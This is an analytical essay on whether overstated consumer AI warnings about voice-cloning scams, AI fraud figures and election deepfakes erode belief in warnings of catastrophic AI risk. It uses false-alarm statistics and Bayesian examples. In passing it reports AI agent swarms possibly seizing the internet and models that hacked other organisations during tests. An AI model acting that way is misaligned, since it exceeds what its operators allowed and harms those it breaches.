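# Do Exaggerated Everyday AI Warnings Weaken Warnings About Catastrophic AI Risk?

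## What would have to happen for everyday AI warnings to weaken serious ones?

In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published an alert about a telephone fraud in which a caller who sounds like a person's grandson says he has wrecked the car, is in jail and needs money. The FTC explained that a scammer can use artificial intelligence (AI) to copy a voice from a short clip posted online. It advised people to distrust the voice and call the grandson back on a number they know is his. In June 2026 the FBI was warning of the same fraud, and it put Americans' losses to AI-related scams in the previous year at more than $893 million, according to Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026).

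Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, gave a very different warning in September 2026. He said that within six months to a year, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing the internet unless developers gave more time to safeguards. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, describes this as one of many similar warnings, including a 2023 statement in which more than 350 researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Much of this fear concerns *loss of control*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios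 are.

The FTC's alert is an *everyday AI warning*, a message to ordinary people about a present, personal danger from AI, such as a scam call or a wrong answer from a chatbot. Amodei's is a *frontier-risk warning*, a message that the most advanced AI systems could cause large-scale or irreversible harm. The worry is that too much exaggeration in everyday warnings will make people unwilling to listen to frontier-risk warnings.

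### The claim, link by link

For that to happen, five things have to be true.

1. Everyday AI warnings overstate the danger.
2. People notice.
3. They lower their trust in the source, or take the subject less seriously.
4. The lower trust carries over to frontier-risk warnings.
5. People or governments then act differently because of it.

The claim fails if any one of these five steps is false, so it can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

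An *exaggerated warning* presents a danger as more likely, larger or more certain than the evidence available at the time supported. A warning about a real danger can still be exaggerated. For example, the FTC told readers that the scammer will "sound just like your loved one", as if this were true of every voice clone. The consumer experts in the Click2Houston story advised listening for unusual pauses and fluctuations in the voice, so presumably some clones are less convincing. Finding out whether everyday warnings usually overstate the danger would require comparing many of them with the evidence.

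People don't automatically notice when a warning is exaggerated. Someone who never gets a call from a cloned voice cannot easily tell whether the alert was inflated or she was lucky. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that residents of the southeastern United States overestimated the accuracy even of tornado warnings, which people can soon check against the weather.

Whether everyday warnings weaken serious ones also depends on whom people stop trusting. *Source credibility* is how competent and honest an audience believes the source of a warning to be. The two warnings above come from different sources, so a person who has stopped trusting the FTC has no reason yet to distrust the head of an AI company. For the distrust to spread, it has to attach to something the two warnings share, either the subject of AI or a larger group such as "the experts" or "the authorities".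 *Spillover* is the general term for a change in belief about one warning, hazard or source caused by experience with another.

Some writers do cite past failed warnings to dismiss warnings about AI. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James A. Lewis dismisses talk of an existential threat from AI as one more panic after many others, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His list includes a famine forecast from 1964, the population fears of the early 1970s and peak oil, but no scam alerts. The essay is good evidence that this argument circulates, but not that failed warnings change minds, because a writer who already thought the AI fears were nonsense would cite the same list.

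The last step is *compliance*, which means doing what a warning advises. Complying with the FTC's alert means hanging up and calling back. A frontier-risk warning gives a private person much less to do. Slowing development, paying for safeguards and passing laws are up to companies and governments, so a fall in public belief matters mainly if it influences them. Veiga reports that the day after Amodei spoke, President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, while accepting that some regulation was necessary. He could have many reasons for that view, and anyone who blames an excess of scam alerts has to show that the alerts were one of them.

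Frontier-risk warnings can also undermine their own credibility. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that policymakers have no agreed, usable definition of loss of control. They fear that this will encourage "crying wolf" over events that fall well short of it, and so feed the suspicion that the whole threat is speculative. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that goes beyond the scope its operators intended, and the July incidents seem to qualify. They hardly meet the Singapore definition, under which people have no clear path back to control. A newspaper reader who hears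 that control has been lost, and then sees life go on, may come to doubt such warnings regardless of anything the FTC says.

### Counting false alarms

Forecasters classify each case by whether they issued a warning and whether the event happened. Suppose a city's fraud office issues an alert in any week when it expects a wave of cloned-voice calls. After 100 weeks, its record looks like this (the numbers are invented).

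| | Wave of calls | No wave |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 5 hits | 15 false alarms |
| **No alert** | 2 missed events | 78 all clear |

A *false alarm* is a warning that isn't followed by the event it warned of. A *missed event* is a harmful event that came without a warning. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are false alarms, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. That is about the figure Lim and colleagues give for American tornado warnings.

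The false alarm *rate*, unlike the ratio, divides the false alarms by all the occasions on which nothing happened, as EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* explains. For the fraud office, that is 15 out of 93, or 16%. The same office can look careless or careful depending on which figure a critic picks. Some papers write "rate" when they mean the ratio, and in 2009 the journal *Weather and Forecasting* published a *Corrigendum* about the confusion, titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

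The office could lower its false alarm ratio by waiting for stronger evidence. If it then issued only 8 alerts, with 4 hits and 4 false alarms, the ratio would drop to 50%, but the office would miss 3 waves instead of 2. Designers of alarms for aviation, health care and industrial plants usually make the opposite choice. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set the threshold very low so that the system misses few critical events, and most of the alarms are false as a result.

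AI warnings don't fit this table neatly. The FTC's alert gave no date or place, so there is no point at which a scorekeeper could say it had failed. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, six months to a year from September 2026, but it applies only if companies don't build the safeguards. If they do build them and nothing happens, a scorekeeper will record a false alarm, even though the warning may have helped prevent the harm.

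### Exaggeration, bad luck and repetition

The table doesn't record how the fraud office worded its alerts, and whether a warning is exaggerated depends on its wording. Suppose every alert gave a one in four chance of a wave. Waves followed 5 of the 20 alerts, so the office's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, would have been perfect despite the 15 false alarms. If every alert had instead announced that a wave was coming, all 20 would have been exaggerated, including the 5 that came true.

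An honest warning of something unlikely will usually look wrong afterwards. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they dismiss him as an alarmist. By the third cry nobody comes, and that time there is a wolf. If his 5% is right, 95 out of 100 such cries will, on average, be false alarms, and the probability of 20 in a row without a wolf is about 36%. The villagers should respond if the chance of a wolf is higher than the *cost–loss ratio*, the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. If responding costs the village $50 of work and saves $5,000 worth of sheep, the ratio is 1%, so a 5% chance of a wolf is reason enough to go. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares the situation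 to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burned.

A commenter on Woods's parable objected that if the boy shouts whenever the odds reach 5%, people will tune him out as they do oversensitive car alarms. That prediction seems right, but it doesn't affect Woods's arithmetic. She is arguing about what the villagers should do, while the five-link chain depends on what people actually do.

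People also disagree about which warnings failed. Lewis counts as false a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. Woods treats Covid-19 as the real danger, like the wolf that finally comes in the fable.

For frontier AI risks, people lack the inputs for the villagers' calculation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%, but no estimate is widely accepted. The costs are also unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

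Repeating a true warning too often is a separate problem from false alarms or exaggeration. The FTC in 2023 and the authorities in the 2026 story gave practically the same good advice. Someone who has now come across it in a bank's email, on the local news and from a nephew may stop reading at the word "voice".

### Why people stop listening

The *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in belief in warnings, or in response to them, caused by earlier false alarms. People learn that the alarm is often wrong and discount it. Evidence that the alarm is more reliable than they think, or a good explanation of why it failed, should reverse the effect. Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), an early book on what he called the false alarm effect, has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining the causes of false alarms. Mackie writes that if the public understands why a false alarm happened, response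 to the next warning usually does not fall.

Wiczorek and Meyer tried a more direct remedy. They had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones on a screen, with help from an automatic aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The students relied too little on the better aid, although it outperformed them. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right raised their trust in that aid and their use of it. This remedy would be hard to apply to warnings about AI catastrophe, because the public gets nothing like the students' 200 rounds.

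*Warning fatigue* is a loose, everyday term for the weariness and inattention that many warnings produce over time. *Habituation* is a stricter term for a response that weakens because a signal is repeated, whether or not the signal is accurate. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) adds that tired senses or muscles do not explain the decline. Proving a warning right would not obviously restore the response, but the response at least partly recovers when the signal stops for a while, according to the list of standard features in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*. *Habituation as optimal filtering* reports that responding also picks up when a different stimulus arrives, and in its model the recovery is greater the less the new stimulus resembles the old one. It is far from certain that public warnings work like laboratory stimuli, but if they do, boredom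 with scam alerts would dull a frontier-risk warning only to the extent that the two look and sound alike.

People lose trust in an institution when they judge the people in charge badly, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with warnings. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency system told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way, and the authorities took more than 30 minutes to correct the mistake. A writer in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, argued afterwards that if the public does not think a source is reliable, it will ignore even accurate warnings from that source. Staying silent would not restore trust, and one correct alert probably would not either. Mackie recommends openness about what went wrong and about what the agency does not know. But if the agency knowingly exaggerated a danger rather than honestly misjudging it, people have reason to doubt its honesty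 rather than its competence, and explaining what happened may only make matters worse.

### The opposite hypothesis

Everyday warnings might instead make people readier to believe serious ones. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes how people tend to judge a danger by whether similar events come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A woman who remembers the cloned grandson can already think of an example of harm from AI when she hears about swarms of agents. But if she remembers officials exaggerating, the same habit can make her doubt the warning.

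Alerts also teach people about AI. The FTC told its readers that AI is "no longer a far-fetched idea out of a sci-fi movie", and a person more or less has to accept that before a warning about loss of control makes sense. In the comments below the alert, one reader asked what the letters AI stand for, and FTC staff answered. Another wrote that she had already received two calls like those the alert described, and that the voice sounded just like her grandson. She probably thinks more highly of the agency for describing what happened to her. Mackie suggests that even false alarms may raise awareness of a hazard, provided the authorities use them to educate people.

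The weakness in this hypothesis is that the two dangers are so different. A thief uses a cloned voice to steal, whereas loss of control means that nobody controls the AI system. People can be very afraid of voice-cloning scams and still find the idea of losing control of AI silly.

Both hypotheses could hold at once, one among people who found the alert useful and the other among people who found it overblown. A poll might then show no change in average belief because a rise in one group offset a fall in the other. A better test would give one group an accurate everyday warning, another an exaggerated one and a third none, then show all three the same frontier-risk warning. If the accurate warning raised belief in the frontier-risk warning and the exaggerated one lowered it, the exaggeration would be to blame, and officials could keep warning people about cloned voices as long as they described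 the danger accurately.

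## How exaggerated are everyday AI warnings?

Nobody can check all everyday AI warnings against the evidence, but three famous ones can be traced to their origins. One is the claim that a scammer needs only three seconds of audio to clone a voice. Another is about how much money Americans lose to AI fraud. The third is a set of predictions that *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, recordings and videos made with AI, would upend the 2024 elections. These warnings became famous partly because they were dramatic, so they are probably more exaggerated than the average scam alert.

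A warning was sound if the evidence available at the time supported it. Some warnings go beyond the evidence when they appear but later come true, and "premature" describes those more fairly than "exaggerated".

### Three seconds of audio

In April 2023, researchers at McAfee, which sells security software, tested voice-cloning tools they had found online. They gave one free tool three to four seconds of a colleague's voice. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) describes the result as a "convincing clone" with an estimated 85% match.

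The 85% figure is less precise than it looks, because the researchers graded the clone themselves, on their own scale, where 85% or more counted as high likeness. They considered pace, rhythm and the sound of breathing as well as the voice. They did not report playing the clone to the woman's family to see if it fooled them. They also found that people with an unusual way of speaking were harder to copy. McAfee argued that a clone may not need to be near-perfect, because a worried relative will take a mental shortcut and accept the voice. That seems plausible, but the company didn't test it.

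Most of these qualifications soon disappeared, and a grade that McAfee's staff had given to one clone of one voice was repeated as a general fact about AI. McAfee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, refers to "just three seconds of audio required to clone a person's voice" and gives the 85% only further down. McAfee's consumer article *Artificial Imposters* opens with "Three seconds of audio is all it takes" and later recommends the company's identity monitoring and data clean-up services. A month after the study came out, Axios' *Generative AI is making voice scams easier to believe* (2023) reported that criminals now needed as little as three seconds of a voice to make a clone for a scam call. SoS-VO's *Your Voice Could Be Your Biggest Vulnerability*, published on a portal for cybersecurity researchers, repeated the claim. Both credited McAfee. Age UK's *AI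 scams*, the British charity's advice page for older people, gives the three seconds without any source.

American government agencies were more careful on this point. The FTC's alert about the cloned grandson, which came out before McAfee's study, mentioned only a short clip. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes voice cloning in its section on AI but doesn't give a number of seconds.

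The three-second claim may well be true now. Trend Micro, another security company, repeated it in *AI Voice Cloning* (April 2026), based on its own researchers' work. But Trend Micro presented three seconds as a recent development, and said that in 2023 the technology "needed a decent audio sample to work". Both companies make money from people's fear of scams, so neither is an ideal judge, but Trend Micro had no obvious reason to understate how dangerous the technology was in 2023. The claim was therefore probably premature when it was first made.

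The number makes little difference to a grandmother who gets the call, because she should hang up and ring her grandson whether the scammer needed three seconds of his voice or three minutes. It matters more for advice about posting recordings online, because someone who believes that three seconds is enough may reasonably conclude that it is already too late to be careful.

### How often it happens

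McAfee tried to measure how often criminals use voice-cloning tools on families through an online survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries. It announced in a press release that AI voice scams had affected "1 in 4 Adults", but only 10% of respondents said a scammer had targeted them personally. Another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew.

The American results are hard to believe. Of the US respondents, 14% said it had happened to them, which would be more than 35 million adults. McAfee reported that 77% of victims across all seven countries lost money. If that rate held for Americans, around 27 million had lost money by mid-April 2023 to a threat that McAfee said it had first seen emerging that year. For comparison, the FBI's complaint center received about one million complaints about all kinds of internet crime in the whole of 2025.

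One likely explanation is that people who get a call from a fake grandson can't tell whether AI was involved. Criminals were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before they had voice-cloning tools. McAfee itself seems not to have separated AI scams from ordinary ones. It presented reader comments on the FTC's alert as accounts from people who had experienced an AI voice scam. One reader, Joaquin, described two frightening calls in which the caller claimed to have spoken to grandma two weeks earlier, although she had been dead for years. The comment doesn't describe the voice, and nothing in it suggests AI.

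The sources also describe the survey differently. The report dates it to April 2023 and lists seven countries, but the consumer article gives the same headline results for a survey of nine countries in January and February.

The FBI's figures come from people who filed complaints, so they have the opposite weakness of missing many victims. They are still the best available guide to which scams cost Americans the most.

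| Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | Amount | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | 100% |
| Fraud carried out online | $17.7 billion | 85% |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud that mentions AI | $632 million | 3.0% |
| Business email fraud that mentions AI | $30 million | 0.1% |
| Family-distress scams | just over $5 million | 0.02% |

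People reported losing $5 million to family-distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is about one dollar in every 4,000 of all reported losses. The FBI doesn't make clear whether the figure covers all such scams or only those involving AI. If it covers all of them, the losses to cloned voices were even smaller. Even if nine out of ten victims were too embarrassed to file a complaint, the true figure would be around $50 million, less than a tenth of the $632 million that people reported losing to AI-related investment fraud.

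Low losses make it hard to defend the claim that a quarter of adults had been "impacted". They don't prove that the calls are rare, because many people hang up, and the warnings may be part of the reason. McAfee's warning about how common the scam was in 2023 looks exaggerated, and most of the exaggeration came from the company.

News outlets can create a similar impression with an accurate number. The June 2026 news story about voice-cloning calls gave the FBI's figure of more than $893 million for losses to AI-related scams. A reader might easily think people lost that much to callers posing as their grandsons, but it is almost 180 times what people reported losing to distress scams.

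### The total cost of AI fraud

The $893 million in AI-related losses also overlaps heavily with losses to cryptocurrency scams. Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026) reported on the FBI's annual report, and its headline was true of the two kinds of scam combined. But complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, which already included $659 million of the AI-related losses. AI therefore added only about $235 million, or 2% of the combined total. A headline about cryptocurrency alone would have been nearly as accurate.

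Other writers argued that the FBI's number was too low. *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), published by the trade site SecureWorld, told readers to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A good argument for this, which the FBI also makes, is that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Someone who spent months messaging a charming investment adviser may never learn that a chatbot wrote the replies.

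However, the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence at all. If a man put his savings into a fake "AI trading fund", his complaint could count even if the thief didn't use AI. So the figure includes some fraud that didn't involve AI, as well as missing some that did. Nobody knows which error is larger, so it's a mistake to call the figure a minimum.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group started from the FBI's data and tried to account for unreported crimes. Its estimate for all internet crime is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, and its estimates for cryptocurrency and AI are also about seven times the FBI's, so it appears to have used the same multiplier for everything. Unreported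 fraud is surely a large problem, but victims of AI fraud are unlikely to underreport at exactly the same rate as everyone else. The estimate also still includes complaints that merely mention AI.

The FBI's tables can't yet show whether AI fraud is growing either, because their comparison of crimes against people over 60 marks the AI category as not captured in 2023 and 2024. A warning that Americans reported $893 million in losses connected with AI in 2025 is sound if it explains what "connected" means. "Billions" may turn out to be right, but it depends on an assumption about unreported crime, and the figure in the Banner Press headline came mostly from cryptocurrency. In this case, the headlines and the advocacy group went further than the officials.

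### The scam that deserved more attention

The same table contains a warning that proved sound. In December 2024 the FBI's complaint center warned that criminals were using generative AI to commit financial fraud. In July 2025 it warned about fake investment clubs that recruit people through social media and messaging apps. According to its annual report, such clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives, and scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each of which looks different to the victim.

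Investment fraud accounted for about 70% of all AI-related losses in 2025. The 4,356 people who filed these complaints reported losing an average of about $145,000 each. These figures also rely on the loose definition of "AI-related", but even if AI played a part in only a tenth of the losses, that tenth would come to $63 million, more than 12 times the reported losses to distress scams.

Age UK's page also warns about these frauds, giving the example of fake videos of Martin Lewis, a well-known British money expert. It tells readers that real public figures don't recommend get-rich-quick schemes, which is good advice however convincing the video is. But the page lists voice cloning first and investment fraud third. A scam that clones a grandson's voice makes a better story than a fake trading website, and warnings seem to depend more on how good the story is than on how much money people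 lose, at least if British losses are similar to American ones.

Some everyday advice has been too reassuring. Age UK says it used to be sensible to test a suspicious video call by asking the person to turn their head or wave a hand. Fakes can now pass both tests. Anyone who still relies on the old advice is more exposed than someone who never heard it, because a successful wave will look like proof.

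### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Government agencies were fairly restrained in their warnings about voice cloning, but some politicians were much less restrained about elections. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, quotes a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a remark that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was making it worse.

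The Knight review cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the predictions with what happened. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. Some of the 78 cases were not deepfakes in the ordinary sense, such as chatbots that gave wrong answers to questions about voting.

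Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. People who made deceptive political content mostly used "cheap fakes" made without AI, such as a recording of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur her words. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in the US campaign.

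Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were to some extent judging their own prediction. Their database surely missed cases too. A German Marshall Fund list had 133 entries, though it began in September 2023. But even several times that number would be small for a year in which dozens of countries voted.

Researchers at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, came to a similar view. They counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the website Europarabct. They found that false statements by politicians and social media influencers far outnumbered misleading AI content. The people who saw the deepfakes tended to be those who already agreed with them.

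Sceptics have stretched this finding too. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* cites the total of 27, although none of the 27 came from the American campaign. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that when the Turing researchers did look at the United States, they found "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation than elsewhere, but still considered those volumes moderate.

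The most famous American case was a robocall in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. It reached up to 20,000 people. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Nobody has shown that the call kept many voters at home, and no similar case became a major story before the November election.

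The warnings may have helped prevent the harm they predicted. After the robocall, federal regulators banned AI-generated voices in such calls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Tuquero that the attention mattered. If he is right, it would be unfair to dismiss the warnings as false alarms.

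This defence probably explains the shortage of deepfakes better than it explains the absence of an upheaval. The safeguards made AI fakes harder to produce, but they did nothing to stop fakes made without AI, which were plentiful and served much the same purpose. If fakes of this kind could swing a national election, the ones made without AI should have done so.

There was also good evidence before 2024 that the upheaval was unlikely. The Knight review cites 2017 work by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American campaigning and added nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. A deepfake might work differently from a leaflet, and a single well-timed fake could matter in a very close race. But anyone predicting upheaval needed to explain why fake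 messages would persuade people when real ones, backed by billions of dollars, barely did.

Jourová said only that deepfakes *could* change voters' preferences, which can't be refuted, but her comparison implied an enormous effect that the evidence at the time didn't support. She and the others exaggerated the threat to the 2024 results. A narrower warning, that politicians could dismiss real evidence as fake, would have held up better. Donald Trump falsely said that a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated, and a candidate for governor of North Carolina blamed AI for offensive posts that CNN had traced to him.

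### The 2026 midterms

The technology kept developing after 2024. Researchers at CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, found that people used AI in the 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to keep voters at home and more sophisticated disinformation. The warnings returned as the US midterms of November 2026 approached. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) opens with a reminder that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election".

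There was much more AI advertising to point to in the 2026 midterms. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). That is more than 2,700 times the $50,000 figure for the 2024 cycle, but still less than 1% of what Americans spent on the whole 2024 campaign. The project considered its count almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect.

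Many earlier warnings were about foreigners, but most of these ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Xinhua adds that much of the content did not disclose the use of AI, though as Chinese state media it has an interest in highlighting the flaws of American elections.

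Foreign operators were also active. In October OpenAI announced that it had stopped an Iranian scheme to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this scheme and tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The chatbots tested consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

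It is still unclear whether any of this changed votes. Shortly before the election, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026), published in El País, said the effect of the ads was yet to be seen. Two weeks after the election, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still described fundamental questions about how well the technology works. The 2026 ads show that predictions of a flood of AI-made political material were premature rather than foolish. They don't yet support the larger prediction that such material would decide elections. If researchers find that $137 million worth of invented scenes swayed about as many voters as ordinary advertising does, that prediction will have failed a second time.

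## How much should a failed warning lower belief in the next one?

The people who said deepfakes would upend the 2024 elections were wrong, which is some reason to trust their next warning less. How much less depends on how often a good source would also have been wrong, and on what people would have to give up to listen. It helps to work out how a sensible person would respond to a false alarm before turning to research on how people actually respond.

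### When a warning is worth issuing

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to Aesop's fable. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work at $10 an hour, for a total cost of $60. A wolf would otherwise eat three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. If *p* is the chance that there is a wolf, staying at home costs the village $600 × *p* on average, while going costs $60 whether or not there is one. The boy should therefore shout whenever *p* is above 60/600, or 10%, which is the village's cost–loss ratio, *C/L*.

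A boy who follows this rule will often be wrong. In the extreme case, where he is never more than 10% sure, 90% of his warnings will be false alarms, and he will still have served the village well. If his estimates are accurate and spread evenly between 10% and 100%, about 45% will be false.

Villagers may stop coming after false alarms, so Roulston and Smith let *q*, the share of people who respond to a warning, fall as false alarms become more common. The boy can then do better by sometimes keeping quiet when he thinks a wolf is fairly likely, because with fewer false alarms, more villagers will come when he does shout.

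The best threshold for warning can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose the villagers lose almost nothing by responding, the boy's estimates are accurate, and they are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If he warns whenever the chance of a wolf is above some threshold *t*, and everyone responds, the village avoids a share 1 − *t*² of its losses. If only a share *q* responds, it avoids *q*(1 − *t*²). Roulston and Smith chose the simplest rule for compliance, *q* = *t*, so if the boy warns at 30%, 30% of the villagers respond. The village then avoids *t* − *t*³ of its losses, which is largest when 1 − 3*t*² = 0, or *t* = 1/√3, about 58%.

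| The boy warns when the chance is above | False alarm ratio | Villagers who respond | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 17% |

Using the villagers' own cost–loss ratio of 10%, instead of a ratio near zero, barely changes the best threshold, which becomes 59%. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That threshold looks far too high for storms that do great damage, unless forecasters are allowing for the public tiring of false alarms.

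The table also shows how much distrust adds to the villagers' losses. If they all responded to every warning above 10%, they would avoid 99% of their losses. If they trust the boy less after false alarms, they avoid at most 38%, however he chooses when to warn.

The 58% figure depends heavily on the rule *q* = *t*, which Roulston and Smith chose for convenience and did not measure. In this example, the rule means nobody would respond to a source whose warnings were false half the time. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false, so if people behaved this way, everyone would ignore the sirens. Roulston and Smith admit the true relationship is poorly understood.

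They also tried gentler and harsher versions of the rule. When responding costs 1% of the possible loss and false alarms put people off only slightly, a boy who raises his threshold for warning from 1% to about 30% can cut the village's costs by more than half. But this works only if he is often fairly sure about wolves. When confident forecasts are rare and people ignore anything short of near-certainty, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because a boy who waits until he is sure will hardly ever give a warning.

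Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated 1,000 years of river floods in a town whose trust in its flood warnings rises after each correct warning and falls after each false alarm or missed flood. In one run, a series of false alarms over about ten years lowered trust. When a severe flood came 12 years later, the forecasters warned of it correctly, but it did more damage than in a version of the simulation where trust had no effect. Even when precautions were free, the forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, because each false alarm lowered trust and so increased the damage from later floods.

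Trust mattered most in simulated towns with strong flood defences. Floods were rare there, so forecasters had few chances to prove themselves and residents had few memories of floods to keep them prepared. False alarms about rare disasters would therefore do more harm and be harder to avoid. But Sawada and colleagues assumed in their equations that false alarms reduce trust, so the simulation shows what would follow from a cry-wolf effect and is no evidence that one exists.

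### Three failures in a row

The listener, by contrast, doesn't know whether the source is reliable, and each failed warning is evidence about that. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the amount by which her belief in the source's reliability should change.

Suppose a source is either careful, in which case 70% of its warnings come true, or an exaggerator, in which case only 20% do. A listener who is 80% sure that the source is careful should give its first warning a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

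The probability of three failed warnings in a row is 0.3³ = 0.027 if the source is careful and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it exaggerates. Weighting these by her starting beliefs gives 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.0216 for the careful source and 0.2 × 0.512 = 0.1024 for the exaggerator, which add up to 0.1240. After three failures, the chance that the source is careful is therefore 0.0216 / 0.1240, or about 17%.

| Failed warnings so far | Chance that the source is careful | Belief in its next warning |
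|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 38% |
| 3 | 17% | 29% |

Her opinion of the source has collapsed, but her belief in its next warning has only halved. For the villagers, a 29% chance of losing $600 is an expected loss of about $172, so they should still spend $60 to prevent it. A $240 precaution would have been worth taking after the first two warnings, but not after the third or fourth. A sensible listener who has been let down keeps taking cheap precautions but becomes more selective about expensive ones.

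She should also raise her belief when a warning comes true. If the fourth one does, her belief in the fifth rises from 29% to 41%.

This example slightly overstates how believable a bad source remains. Her belief can never fall below 20%, however many warnings fail, because she assumed that even an exaggerator is right one time in five. Suppose she had also allowed a 5% chance that the source is a crank who is never right, and reduced the chance that it is careful by the same amount. After ten failures her belief would fall to 6%, and the villagers would be right to stay at home.

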